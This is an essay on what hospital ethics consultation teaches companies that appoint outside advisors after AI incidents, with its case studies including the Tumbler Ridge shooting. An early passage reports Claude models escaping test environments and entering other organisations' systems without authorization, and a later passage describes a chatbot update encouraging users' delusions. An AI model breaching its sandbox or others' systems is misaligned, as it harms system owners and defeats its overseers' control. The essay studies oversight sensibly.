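# Lessons from hospital ethics consultation for outside advisors on AI incidents

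## What hospital ethics consultation is, and where an AI incident differs

Ethics consultation is a hospital service that helps patients, families and staff when they are unsure or disagree about what should happen in a patient's care. It handles questions that medical knowledge alone cannot settle, such as whether to keep treating a dying person or who may speak for a patient who cannot. Nearly every large hospital in the United States has such a service, usually as part of an ethics committee, a standing group that also writes hospital policy and teaches staff.

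Companies that develop AI now face similar questions. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or a company's handling of it, caused or nearly caused harm. For example, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Engineers can repair a test environment, but the company might reasonably want an outsider's judgment on what it owes the owners of those systems and when it may start testing again. Hospitals have sought such judgment from outsiders and semi-outsiders for about half a century. Their experience is the best-documented precedent available, though it only partly fits the AI case.

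### A case at the bedside

In an invented but ordinary case, an 81-year-old woman has spent three weeks on a ventilator after a stroke. Her doctors want to stop treatment because they believe more of it will only prolong her dying. Her son insists that they continue, and her daughter is not sure. A nurse who has looked after the woman most nights calls the ethics service.

The consultant reads the chart first, then talks separately to the doctors, the nurse and the two children. The consultant learns that a neurologist told the son in the first week that recovery was possible, and that nobody has told him since that the outlook is worse. The daughter remembers what her mother said after a brother's long death in hospital. The consultant also checks whether the woman left written instructions, and which relative state law recognises as her surrogate, the person who may decide for her. Then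 everyone meets. The doctors explain plainly what they expect to happen, and the consultant asks the children what their mother would have chosen, not what they want for her. Afterwards the consultant writes a note that sets out the question, the facts and the ethically acceptable courses of action, or the one course that seems best. The surrogate and the attending physician, the doctor in charge of the woman's care, still make the decision.

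In *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts*, Annas and Grodin (2016) draw on their experience at a large city hospital that serves many poor patients. The two situations most likely to bring a call there are a patient with no family available and a family that demands treatment the clinicians no longer think will help. They also believe that the vast majority of so-called ethical disputes are really problems of communication and group dynamics. This is a judgment from practice, not a measurement, but it explains why the consultant in the example spent so long finding out who had told the son what.

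### From the Seattle committee to certification

Histories of hospital ethics consultation usually begin in the early 1960s, when Belding Scribner, working at Swedish Hospital in Seattle, developed a permanent shunt that let doctors repeatedly connect a patient to a dialysis machine through the same blood vessels. People whose kidneys had failed could now live indefinitely, but Scribner's centre had only 17 places and far more candidates. He appointed a surgeon and a group of lay people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to work out non-medical criteria for choosing among them. Aulisio (2016) reports in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* that they considered age, sex, marital status, income, net worth and "future potential". When the press described the arrangement, critics accused the members of grading people by social worth and nicknamed them the "God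 Committee". Aulisio does not count the group as an ethics committee in the modern sense, but he credits Scribner with seeing that, beyond a few obvious medical exclusions, no medical fact could determine who should get a place.

The second landmark is a court case, *In re Quinlan*. In April 1975 friends found Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, unresponsive after a drug overdose. She remained in a vegetative state, and after some months her parents asked the hospital to take her off the respirator. Her doctors refused. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the parents. The judges suspected that fear of malpractice suits and prosecution had strongly influenced medical standards, and they wanted a way to free physicians from that fear. They quoted a pediatrician, Karen Teel, who had described hospital ethics committees made up of physicians, social workers, attorneys and theologians. She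 wrote that the committees' status was "more that of an advisory body than of an enforcing body".

The court in the Quinlan case then gave the committee a job that barely resembled Teel's description. Annas and Grodin explain that if the committee agreed there was no reasonable possibility of Quinlan returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", her doctors would be immune from legal liability for removing the ventilator. That is a question for neurologists, so New Jersey came to call such bodies "prognosis committees" and limited them to neurologists and neurosurgeons. No other state's courts gave committees the power to confer immunity. A looser idea spread instead, that a group inside the hospital could help settle conflicts before anyone went to court.

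The President's Commission, a federal advisory body on ethical questions in medicine and research, considered hospital ethics committees in 1983, but accounts of its position differ. Aulisio writes that the Commission endorsed creating and using them. According to the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995), the Commission thought committees were a sensitive, rapid and private way to protect patients who could not decide for themselves, but it wanted more study of their use and results before anyone recommended them, let alone required them. In the same years, the Reagan administration tried to police the treatment of newborns with severe disabilities through the "Baby Doe" rules, and medical associations promoted local committees as an alternative to federal investigators. Hospitals set up committees without waiting for the studies. By Aulisio's figures, the share of US hospitals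 with an ethics committee rose from about 1 percent in the early 1980s to more than 60 percent by the end of the decade.

Accreditation drove most of the remaining growth in ethics committees. The Joint Commission, the private body that accredits US hospitals, had recommended that each hospital have some "mechanism" for ethical issues in patient care, and in 1992 it made this a requirement. By the late 1990s, more than 90 percent of hospitals had a committee. The requirement is loose. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of clinical ethicists' employment and pay, reproduces the 2023 wording, which requires a hospital to have a process through which staff, patients and families can address ethical issues. The hospital doesn't have to run a consultation service.

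Standards and credentials for the people doing the work came last, after committees and a mandate. *Conceptualizing and Fostering the Quality of CES Through a Dutch National Network* reports that twenty-one scholars, meeting six times over two years, produced the first American list of core competencies in 1998. A national survey in 1999–2000 then found that practice varied widely and that few practitioners had much training. Fox (2016), who led the survey, writes in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* that bioethicists called the results a "wake-up call". The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), which publishes the main US standards, responded over the following two decades with a revised competencies report, a code of ethics and, by 2019, a certification program for individual consultants. An AI company that appoints outside advisors today is roughly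 where hospitals were before 1983, but it can learn from what hospitals did next.

### The national survey

Much of what we know about ethics consultation in ordinary American hospitals, rather than in a few famous teaching hospitals, comes from the follow-up to that first survey. For *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) drew a random sample of 600 from the 4,687 general hospitals in the American Hospital Association's database. They stratified the sample by number of beds and deliberately oversampled large hospitals, which do far more consultations. Hospitals with 500 beds or more made up 6 percent of all hospitals but 27 percent of the sample, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. A research assistant telephoned each hospital until someone confirmed being the person most actively involved in ethics consultation, and that person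 answered up to 105 questions online or by phone. Between March 2017 and September 2018, 462 hospitals took part, a response rate of 77.1 percent.

The researchers estimated that 86.3 percent of hospitals had an ethics consultation service. Fourteen percent of those services had handled no case in the previous year, so about 74 percent of hospitals had an active service. Hospitals nationwide handled about 68,000 case consultations a year, up from 35,000 in 2000.

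The median service, however, handled only three cases a year, the same as in 2000, while the mean was 17 and the busiest service reported 750. Almost all the growth was in hospitals with 400 beds or more. These make up a tenth of all hospitals but handle nearly half of all cases, judging by the averages Fox and colleagues give for each hospital size. Among hospitals with at least 500 beds, the median was 32 cases a year. Fox told the Greenwall Foundation, which funded the study, that large and small hospitals are "two completely different worlds" (*After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain*, 2021).

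Hospitals organise the work in three ways. The table gives the model that each active service said it generally used.

| Model | Share of active services, 2017–18 | Share in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Small team drawn from the committee or service | 65.1% | 68% |
| Individual consultant | 18.6% | 9% |
| Full ethics committee | 16.3% | 23% |

A typical case involves about four people, not a dozen deliberating around a table. One practical reason, according to Annas and Grodin, is that many committees meet once a month, and a patient on a ventilator cannot wait that long. Lone consultants are most common in big hospitals, where they handle 40 percent or more of cases, probably because those hospitals have enough cases to justify paying someone to do the work.

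These numbers may be imprecise because respondents reported on their own services, and the researchers presume they did so mainly from memory. The figures on consultation models also rest on few small hospitals. Only 16 hospitals with fewer than 100 beds remained in that part of the analysis, and they represent roughly 1,300 such hospitals with active services. The prevalence and volume estimates are more reliable. Fox pointed out in 2016 that academics affiliated with large teaching hospitals dominate the wider literature, so much of the published advice on how to consult comes from hospitals that do it every week. An AI developer may have a teaching hospital's budget, but if it calls in advisors after two or three incidents a year, it will have about as much practice as the median hospital. The survey suggests that few practitioners at such hospitals hold a bioethics qualification and that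 formal evaluation is rare.

### The outsiders an AI company may engage

"Outside advisor" can refer to people who do very different jobs. A moral advisor, such as an ethicist or a religious scholar, advises the company on what ought to be done. A domain advisor knows the field where the harm occurred. This might be a psychiatrist if a chatbot has worsened a user's delusions, or a security specialist if a model has broken into a computer system. Auditors and investigators establish facts or check compliance. An oversight board is a standing body that reviews the company's decisions and may have the power to block them. The table shows what each might have to answer in the kind of incident that Anthropic reported.

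| Outsider | A question after a model enters someone else's system | Nearest hospital counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | What does the company owe the system's owner beyond what the law demands? | Ethics consultant |
| Domain advisor | How serious was the intrusion, and what would prevent another? | Specialist physician giving a second opinion |
| Auditor or investigator | What happened, and did the safeguards work as the company described them? | Team investigating a medical error |
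| Oversight board | May the company resume this kind of test? | Institutional review board |

An institutional review board examines proposed research on human subjects. Federal law requires it, and federal regulations define its scope and decision criteria. Annas and Grodin contrast the board with the ethics committee, whose membership, authority and accountability nobody has ever firmly established.

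People have long confused these roles. The New Jersey court gave a neurologist's question to what it called an "ethics committee". Scribner recognised that choosing among dialysis patients was a moral matter, but he had a group made up mostly of lay people make the choice, whereas an ethics consultant would only have advised. A company can make the same mistakes. It will get a poor answer if it asks an ethicist whether a safeguard would have stopped the intrusion. A security specialist asked whether to tell the public will give a personal opinion, which the company may then treat as expert advice.

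The distinction has become urgent because AI companies are about to hire many outsiders. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in the White House's later statement) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended). An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all the people doing this work.

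In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

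An auditor under the accord examines whether the company's controls work. The audit does not cover whether the company ought to have run the test, or what it should now do for people its model has harmed, so these auditors are not advisors in the sense meant here. A company could receive a clean audit and still have treated the victims of an incident badly. Audit findings also do not compel anyone to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement to fix the deficiencies they find. She was speaking of evaluators, but the problem is worse for moral advisors, because a company can dispute a moral judgment more easily than a failed test.

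### Where the comparison fails

Aulisio identifies four features of the problems that led to hospital ethics committees. Technology had created choices that people had never faced, the answers depended on values that medicine could not supply, the people involved did not share the same values, and there was little time. Many AI incidents have all four features, which is the main argument for learning from hospitals. But AI incidents also differ from hospital cases in several ways that affect how much weight to give each piece of hospital evidence.

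One difference is timing. Fox and colleagues defined a case consultation as one about a specific, active patient case, so the decision is still to be made, whereas an AI incident has already happened. Hospitals have other procedures for things that have gone wrong. In a root cause analysis, a team reconstructs an error step by step and looks for the conditions that allowed it, such as two drugs with similar labels or a ward short of nurses. In peer review, clinicians judge whether a colleague's care met professional standards. Ethics consultation replaces neither, and a company that wants to know why its model misbehaved should borrow from those procedures instead.

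After an AI incident, the company still has to decide whether to put the model back into service, whom to warn and what to offer the people who were hurt, so the mismatch with hospital consultation is smaller than it first appears. Reviewing past cases is also a normal part of an ethics committee's work, even if consultants mostly work on current patients. Annas and Grodin list the review of complicated past cases that expose systemic problems among the uncontroversial activities of ethics committees. They say reviewing ongoing cases can cause controversy, since it may seem to give the committee power to decide.

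It is harder to find out what the harmed people would want after an AI incident. A hospital consultant can visit the patient and talk to relatives who have known the patient for decades. In the Quinlan case, the court let Karen's father, as her guardian, and her family judge what she would have chosen. Suppose instead that a company alters a chatbot that millions of people use, and the new version encourages a small fraction of them in dangerous beliefs. Nobody can list those users, and some of them do not know that anything happened. They have no guardian to speak for them and would probably disagree about what they want from the company, so an advisor has no single person whose choice they can try to judge.

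Advisors in that position are reasoning about a policy for a population, so their task is closer to the Seattle committee's than to that of the consultant in the stroke case. Seattle is a discouraging precedent because the committee had named candidates to consider and still used income and marital status when left to devise its own criteria. Moral advisors to an AI company will need some substitute for an individual patient, and past consultations about individual patients offer little help in finding one.

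The law also gives hospital ethics advice force, even though following it is nearly always formally optional. The people who receive the advice hold licences they can lose, and they owe each patient a duty that courts enforce. The Quinlan judges restated that duty as the care, knowledge and skill that an average member of the profession would exercise. Annas and Grodin say that when an expert committee agrees that a plan is consistent with good clinical practice, the likelihood of a successful lawsuit "approaches zero". Some physicians they have worked with find it extremely difficult to reject a committee's advice, because a patient who then fared worse might sue. A physician who does depart from the advice is expected to explain why in the health record.

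Little of this applies to AI developers. Companies face lawsuits and regulators, but most of their engineers and executives hold no professional licence, and courts have no settled standard of care for how a competent developer decides to relaunch a model. The moral advisor usually has no recognised credential for the role either. A company that ignores the advice may face no consequences. Findings about how often doctors accept ethics recommendations therefore cannot be used to predict how often AI companies will. Any force the advice has must come mostly from the terms of reference, the written agreement that sets the advisors' question, powers, access, pay, confidentiality and right to publish.

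Liability law also gave hospitals a reason to want ethics committees for the wrong purpose, managing legal risk. A committee of the American Hospital Association once recommended that every ethics committee include at least three lawyers: one for the hospital, one for the committee and one to give neutral advice. Annas and Grodin are glad that this view did not prevail, and they insist that ethics committees should leave risk management to the hospital's legal team. An AI company faces a stronger temptation to use its advisors this way. In the stroke case, the hospital employs both the consultant and one side of the dispute, which is already awkward. After an AI incident, the company that chooses and pays the advisors is usually the party whose conduct is in question.

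## Deciding when to call outside advisors and what to ask them

An AI company usually also decides when to call its advisors and what to ask them, and these choices can determine much of the outcome before the advisors read any documents. Most hospitals do not let the attending physician control when ethics consultants are called, and their experience gives some idea of what limiting that control achieves.

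### Sorting the questions

People dealing with an incident tend to ask all their questions at once. In the earlier example, a chatbot update encouraged dangerous beliefs in a small fraction of users. Suppose one of those users stopped taking medication and is now in hospital. The company would have four kinds of questions, each needing a different person to answer it.

| Kind of question | Example | Who should answer |
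|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which change to the model caused the behaviour, and how many conversations show it? | Investigator |
| What does the law require? | Must the company notify a regulator, and which records must it keep? | Lawyer |
| What is known about the harm? | How does a chatbot's agreement affect someone with early psychosis? | Domain advisor |
| What ought the company to do? | Should it look for other affected users if that means reading private conversations? | Moral advisor |

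The advisors' answers depend on one another. A moral advisor cannot weigh the case for warning users without a rough idea of how many are at risk and how badly the beliefs could hurt them. Advisors can still help before the investigation is finished by giving conditional advice, such as warning everyone if the number is large and contacting people individually if it is small.

The hardest questions to assign are those that are both technical and moral. "Is the model safe enough to put back into service?" sounds technical, but it also has a moral part. Engineers and psychiatrists can estimate how often the model will still fail and how a failure affects a vulnerable person. The moral question is how many such failures the company may accept for the sake of everyone who finds the product useful. The company should separate the two parts and send the psychiatrist only the technical one.

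A company in this position might ask its moral advisor, "Did we act responsibly, and is the new version safe?" The first half is about the past, so the company could quote a favourable answer, but an unfavourable one would change nothing. The advisor isn't qualified to answer the second half. A better question would be: "We have restored the old version. Our staff could find most of the affected users, but only by reading private conversations. Should we do that and contact them, send a general notice to everyone, or do neither? Have we missed an option?" This question concerns a decision that is still open, gives the relevant facts, and leaves the advisor room to reject all the company's options.

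Hospital ethics consultants also answer this broader sort of question. In the national survey of US hospitals, 72.4 percent had done at least one consultation that was not about a current patient. The researchers estimate that hospitals do about half as many of these as case consultations, for a combined total of just over 100,000 a year.

### Requests, and what a right to ask is worth

A consultation can start because someone involved asks for it, because a rule requires it, or because management wants it. On paper, US hospitals make it easy to ask. Every consultation service in the national survey let anyone involved in a case request a consultation, and 97.6 percent did not require the attending physician's permission. Only three of the twelve professional standards that the researchers checked were met by more than three-quarters of services, and these were two of them. In the stroke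 case, the nurse is worried about the doctors' plan, so a permission rule would let the doctors block a review of their own decision.

Yet in 56 percent of hospitals, patients and families never ask for a consultation. Low volume may explain some of this. If families made one in five requests, about half of the services with three cases a year, the median, would see no family request in a given year. But many people don't hear of ethics consultation until a staff member mentions it. Families may also fear that calling in an ethicist will sound like an accusation against the doctors and nurses caring for their relative. If families don't know they can request a consultation, or are afraid to, staff still decide in practice which cases get one.

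Few requests are therefore poor evidence of few problems. Fox and colleagues used the same survey to work out why some hospitals do far more consultations than others. Size, location and links to a medical school all mattered, but mostly because they were associated with differences in ethics staffing, especially the number of full-time staff. They call ethics consultation "supply-sensitive care", meaning that the amount depends on how much the hospital can provide. The analysis cannot rule out that busy hospitals hire more ethics staff because they have more cases. Still, if an AI company opens an ethics inbox but gives nobody time to read it, the company should not conclude from a small number of messages that its users are content.

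For an AI company, requests for advice could come from employees, users or outsiders. Employees are in the best position to ask because they see incidents first, but they may fear for their jobs. Many affected users will not know that anything went wrong. Outsiders may have no connection with the company. If a user plans to attack a school, for example, the pupils don't know that the conversation exists, so a right to request advice doesn't help them. Someone else has to request it for them, or a rule has to trigger the request automatically.

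### Automatic triggers

Some hospitals require consultation in defined cases. In 2013, Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital, a 1,300-bed hospital in Taiwan, adopted a policy that requires its ethics team to become involved whenever a patient, relative or staff member asks to stop life-sustaining treatment. The team consists of a physician, a palliative care nurse, a social worker and a psychologist. They visit the patient, review the records and hold a structured meeting with the family and clinicians. They have no legal authority to override the patient's surrogate.

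Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, followed 1,150 adults in intensive care who went through this process between 2013 and 2020. Despite the title, the policy covered everyone for whom withdrawal was being considered, and only 437 had neurological conditions. The researchers compared those 437 with the other 713 and looked for trends over the eight years.

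| Measure | Neurological patients, 2013–14 | Neurological patients, 2018–20 | Other patients, 2013–14 | Other patients, 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between family and clinical team | 59.3% | 40.1% | 44.6% | 30.6% |
| Conflict within the clinical team | 20.4% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| Average days from intensive care admission to consultation | 17.0 | 12.1 | 16.9 | 14.1 |

Lin and colleagues credit the mandatory policy and their way of consulting with much of this improvement, but they acknowledge that they would need a separate control group to show cause and effect. Every patient in the study had a consultation, and the data start when the policy did, so there is no group without the policy to compare them with. The number of consultations rose every year, so the later patients may have included more of the easy cases. The consultation team recorded whether a conflict existed,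 and two investigators who had taken part in the process compiled the data.

The study is better evidence that a hospital can keep such a rule going. The team saw an average of nearly three of these patients a week, about as many as the median US ethics service sees in a year. A mandatory rule also weakens the link between staffing and consultation that Fox and colleagues found, because the hospital has to provide enough staff for the consultations its policy requires. And nobody needs courage to call the ethics team, since the call is routine and doesn't imply that anyone did wrong.

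Two features of the Taiwanese policy are less attractive for an AI company. First, the rule takes effect only when someone proposes stopping treatment, and even in the later years the average patient had by then been in intensive care for about twelve to fourteen days. Families and doctors may already have been arguing for a while. The team did start approaching some patients before anyone formally called it, and other researchers have run trials of proactive consultation. Second, the team leader sometimes also served as the second specialist whom Taiwanese law requires to certify that a patient is terminally ill. One person then gives both the medical opinion and the ethical guidance that relies on it, which sorting the questions should prevent.

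A trigger can also cover too many incidents, in which case advisors will skim them and approve whatever the company proposes. Earlier reports on mandatory policies, cited by Lin and colleagues, treated a rise in the number of consultations as success, but that number would rise even if advisors only skimmed the incidents.

If a company has neither a usable right to request advice nor a trigger, management decides case by case whether to call outside advisors. This lets managers match the advisor to an incident that no rule covers and avoid wasting anyone's time on trivial ones. But the managers who decide whether to invite scrutiny are often the ones whose decisions the advisors would examine.

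### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to the police account in Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

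OpenAI had come across the attacker eight months before the attack. Its vice president of global policy gave the company's version in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system detected the attacker's ChatGPT account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack, when her name became public.

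The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) adds that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, and some urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. Local police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Nobody connected this history with the conversations OpenAI had seen.

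Accounts differ on who overruled the worried employees. Thirty complaints filed on September 2 by people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Neither side's account of June 2025 mentions anyone from outside OpenAI.

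Other facts are still emerging, and a company that waited for the investigators to finish before asking what it owed the town would not have asked yet. In September the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it says were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. It did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026), so the messages are weak evidence of what OpenAI's reviewers saw. In October a suspect from Washington State faced a conspiracy charge over the shooting, Holliday (2026) reports in *‘I shot them’*.

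The dates in O'Leary's letter show that OpenAI turned to outside experts before the shooting. She wrote, sixteen days after the attack, that the company had partnered with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria for telling the police, but she didn't give the month or any names. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI can refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help to assess difficult cases.

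More consultation followed the attack:

- **February 26:** O'Leary promised to work with the Canadian government and experts to strengthen the criteria further.
- **Early March:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts into the company's safety decisions and to review past flagged cases, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026).
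- **April 28:** OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) listed psychologists, psychiatrists, and civil liberties and law enforcement experts among those who guide its work, without naming any of them.
- **October 30:** the company said it was working with mental health and violence prevention experts on automated ways to intervene earlier, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports.

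In April, Altman also told the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (CP24, 2026).

Nearly all of these people are domain advisors. The civil liberties experts come closest to giving moral advice, and neither the February letter nor the April post mentions an ethicist. Yet OpenAI's threshold in June 2025, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, involved a moral judgment as well as a prediction. Suppose a specialist in threat assessment estimated that one in 500 people who write such messages goes on to attack someone. Clinical knowledge can't determine whether that risk justifies sending police to the homes of the other 499. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause, so someone at the company had already decided how much each should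 count.

Informed people disagree about how to strike that balance. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that companies refer credible, specific and imminent threats to the police after a human has reviewed them. It would leave worrying but not clearly illegal material to the company's discretion. OpenAI's revised criteria require less specificity. A moral advisor could have helped set the threshold in advance, when there was time to think about both the people who might be attacked and the users who might be wrongly reported.

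### What an earlier trigger would have looked like

Nobody writing a rule before June 2025 could have had this attacker in mind, so a fair test is whether a simple, general rule would have flagged the case using only what OpenAI knew at the time. A rule to call an outside advisor whenever reviewers disagree about a danger to life would have done so. About a dozen people debated the account and some wanted to call the police, which is a good sign that the case was too close for the company to settle alone. Under this rule, OpenAI could have sent the conversations that day to an outside threat-assessment specialist and asked only how likely this person was to hurt someone and what the police might know that would change the answer. The specialist would be a domain advisor, because a moral advisor can help little with a single account in a few hours.

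OpenAI may have had a second chance to alert the police when it revised its criteria. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. If those criteria were in force before February 10, which is unclear from her letter, rechecking old cases against them could have brought the account to police attention before the attack. Altman's reported promise to review past cases came about a month too late for that. Requiring staff to reopen closed cases whenever the threshold changes would take fairly little work, since the company has already collected and sorted the material.

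Either trigger might not have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the attacker, and a referral might have led only to one more visit. Hindsight also makes the case look clearer than it was, because the public does not know how many other users alarmed OpenAI's reviewers and then harmed nobody. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, but it gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a further limit, a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it is supposed to review.

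OpenAI has since announced an automatic trigger that restricts users. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A trigger for outside advice would instead restrict the company's freedom to decide alone.

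### A sample trigger rule

A developer could start from the following rule and adjust the time limits with experience.

1. The person leading the response contacts an outside advisor within 24 hours if any of these things happens:
   - Someone dies or suffers a serious injury, and the AI system may have contributed.
   - Trained reviewers disagree about whether a user is likely to seriously harm someone, or a manager rejects their recommendation to warn the police or a possible victim.
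   - A model enters a computer system without its owner's permission.
   - The company plans not to tell people about a harm that it knows it caused them.
2. If danger looks imminent, reviewers contact the emergency services first and the advisor afterwards.
3. Any employee or contractor who has worked on the matter may call the advisor directly, without a manager's permission. The company also publishes an address where users and outsiders can ask for a review, and mentions it in every notice about an incident.
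4. The response leader sorts the open questions into fact, law, harm and moral judgment, sends each to the right person, and lists the decisions that the company has not yet made.
5. When the company changes a threshold for acting on dangerous behaviour, staff apply the new one to the past year's closed cases within 30 days. They begin with the cases that divided the reviewers.
6. A manager who decides that a trigger does not apply writes down the reason, and the board committee responsible for safety reads these notes every quarter.

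The second condition in the first clause will probably produce the most work. Before adopting the rule, the company should count how many of the previous year's incidents would have met each condition. If reviewers disagree about dangerous users several times a day, one advisor on call will not be enough. The company will then need to hire a rota of threat-assessment specialists or limit the condition to cases where a reviewer has recommended calling the police.

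## Settling how much power the advisors have

Before the advisors start work, the company should settle in the terms of reference what will happen if it dislikes their answer, because once the advice has arrived, everyone knows which rule would suit them. Calling the group an ethics board doesn't establish how much power it has. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines such a board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers both a group the company can ignore and one that can overrule the chief executive.

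### Three levels of authority

In the earlier example, a company's chatbot update encouraged dangerous beliefs. The company's moral advisor recommends finding and contacting each affected user, but the company would rather send everyone a general notice.

| Advisor's authority | What the company must do if it disagrees |
|---|---|
| Advice the company may ignore | Nothing. It sends the general notice. |
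| Advice with a duty to respond | Explain in writing, by a set date, why it prefers the general notice. |
| Binding decision | Contact the users individually. |

Advice that the company may ignore is easy to arrange, and it can be candid. Executives will describe a half-formed plan to someone who cannot veto it, and the advisor can think aloud without worrying that a stray remark will become policy. The weakness is that the company faces no consequences for ignoring the advice. Outsiders cannot tell whether managers considered the recommendation or even read it, and the company can truthfully say that it consulted an expert either way.

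Under a duty to respond, the company still decides, but it has to answer each recommendation with reasons, which the advisor can then test. If the company refuses to contact users because its staff would have to read private conversations, the advisor can ask whether software could pick out the accounts instead. One drawback is that a letter explaining why a company chose not to warn people could become evidence in a lawsuit, so its lawyers will want the letter to be vague. The company can also reject every recommendation and still meet the duty, as long as it gives its reasons on time.

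Only a binding decision holds when the company badly wants to do something else, but making one demands much more of the advisors. An ethicist who has spent a week on the case may not know that individual messages would breach another country's privacy law. Advisors with the power to decide need staff, full access to the facts, a way to hear objections, and someone who can correct them when they are wrong. Executives might also hand over unpopular choices to avoid responsibility for them. Company directors have legal duties that they generally cannot pass to an outsider, so a company will usually bind itself only on narrow questions.

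### Why most hospital consultants only advise

Hospital ethics consultants advise on decisions about a patient's care but don't make them. The basic reason is that they don't live with the results, as the patient does, or answer for them, as the physician does.

The American Medical Association's *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care*, a 1999 report by its ethics council, applies this reasoning to disputes like the one in the stroke case. The council looked for an objective definition of "futile" treatment and concluded that none was possible. One proposal would call a treatment futile if it works in no more than 1 percent of attempts, but people disagree about what counts as working. A drug might save the kidneys of a patient who will never be conscious again, and families will differ on whether that is worthwhile.

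The council therefore recommended a process in which physician and patient discuss their values before a crisis if they can, then make decisions together at the bedside. If they disagree, a consultant can help them talk but is not there to resolve the conflict "single-handedly". The dispute may then go to an ethics committee, which must give the patient's side a full voice. If it continues, the hospital looks for another physician, and then another hospital, willing to do what the patient or family wants. The physician may stop treatment only when that search fails, so the view that treatment merely prolongs dying can decide the matter "only if all available physicians in all institutions share this perspective".

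The council also relied on court rulings. When a hospital asked for permission to withdraw treatment from a patient named Helga Wanglie, her husband successfully argued that his view of what she would want should prevail over the medical team's. The council took this case and others as support for ranking the choice of the patient, or of her family or proxy, above the physician's recommendation. A committee with binding powers would disturb that ranking. But another ruling, *Gilgunn v. Massachusetts General Hospital*, upheld the medical profession's right to refuse to provide treatment it considered futile, and the council called the legal consequences of stopping treatment uncertain.

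An AI company should be careful about borrowing this argument. Keeping hospital advice optional protects patients because they have the most at stake and can reject it. The chatbot users in the example don't get to decide anything, so giving the advisors no power benefits the company, whose conduct is in question.

The point about responsibility applies better to AI incidents. The company controls the model and the data, it can repair the damage, and the injured users will sue it, so someone there should be responsible for the decision. That is a reason to let the company decide, but it should still have to explain its decision, as a physician should.

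### The Texas exception

The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 created an immunity like the one in the *Quinlan* ruling, but for the opposite kind of dispute. If a hospital committee agrees that treatment is inappropriate, doctors can receive legal protection for withdrawing it when the family wants to continue.

The procedure is in section 166.046 of the state's Health and Safety Code. For a patient on life support, it now works like this:

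1. The attending physician refuses to follow a decision to continue treatment.
2. The hospital's ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal. The attending physician may not be a member, and life support continues during the review.
3. The hospital gives the patient's surrogate at least seven days' written notice of the meeting. The surrogate may attend and receives a written explanation of the committee's decision.
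4. If the committee agrees with the physician and the surrogate still objects, the hospital must make a reasonable effort to transfer the patient to someone willing to continue treatment.
5. Life support continues for 25 days after the surrogate receives the written decision. If nobody has accepted the patient by then, the physician may withdraw it.

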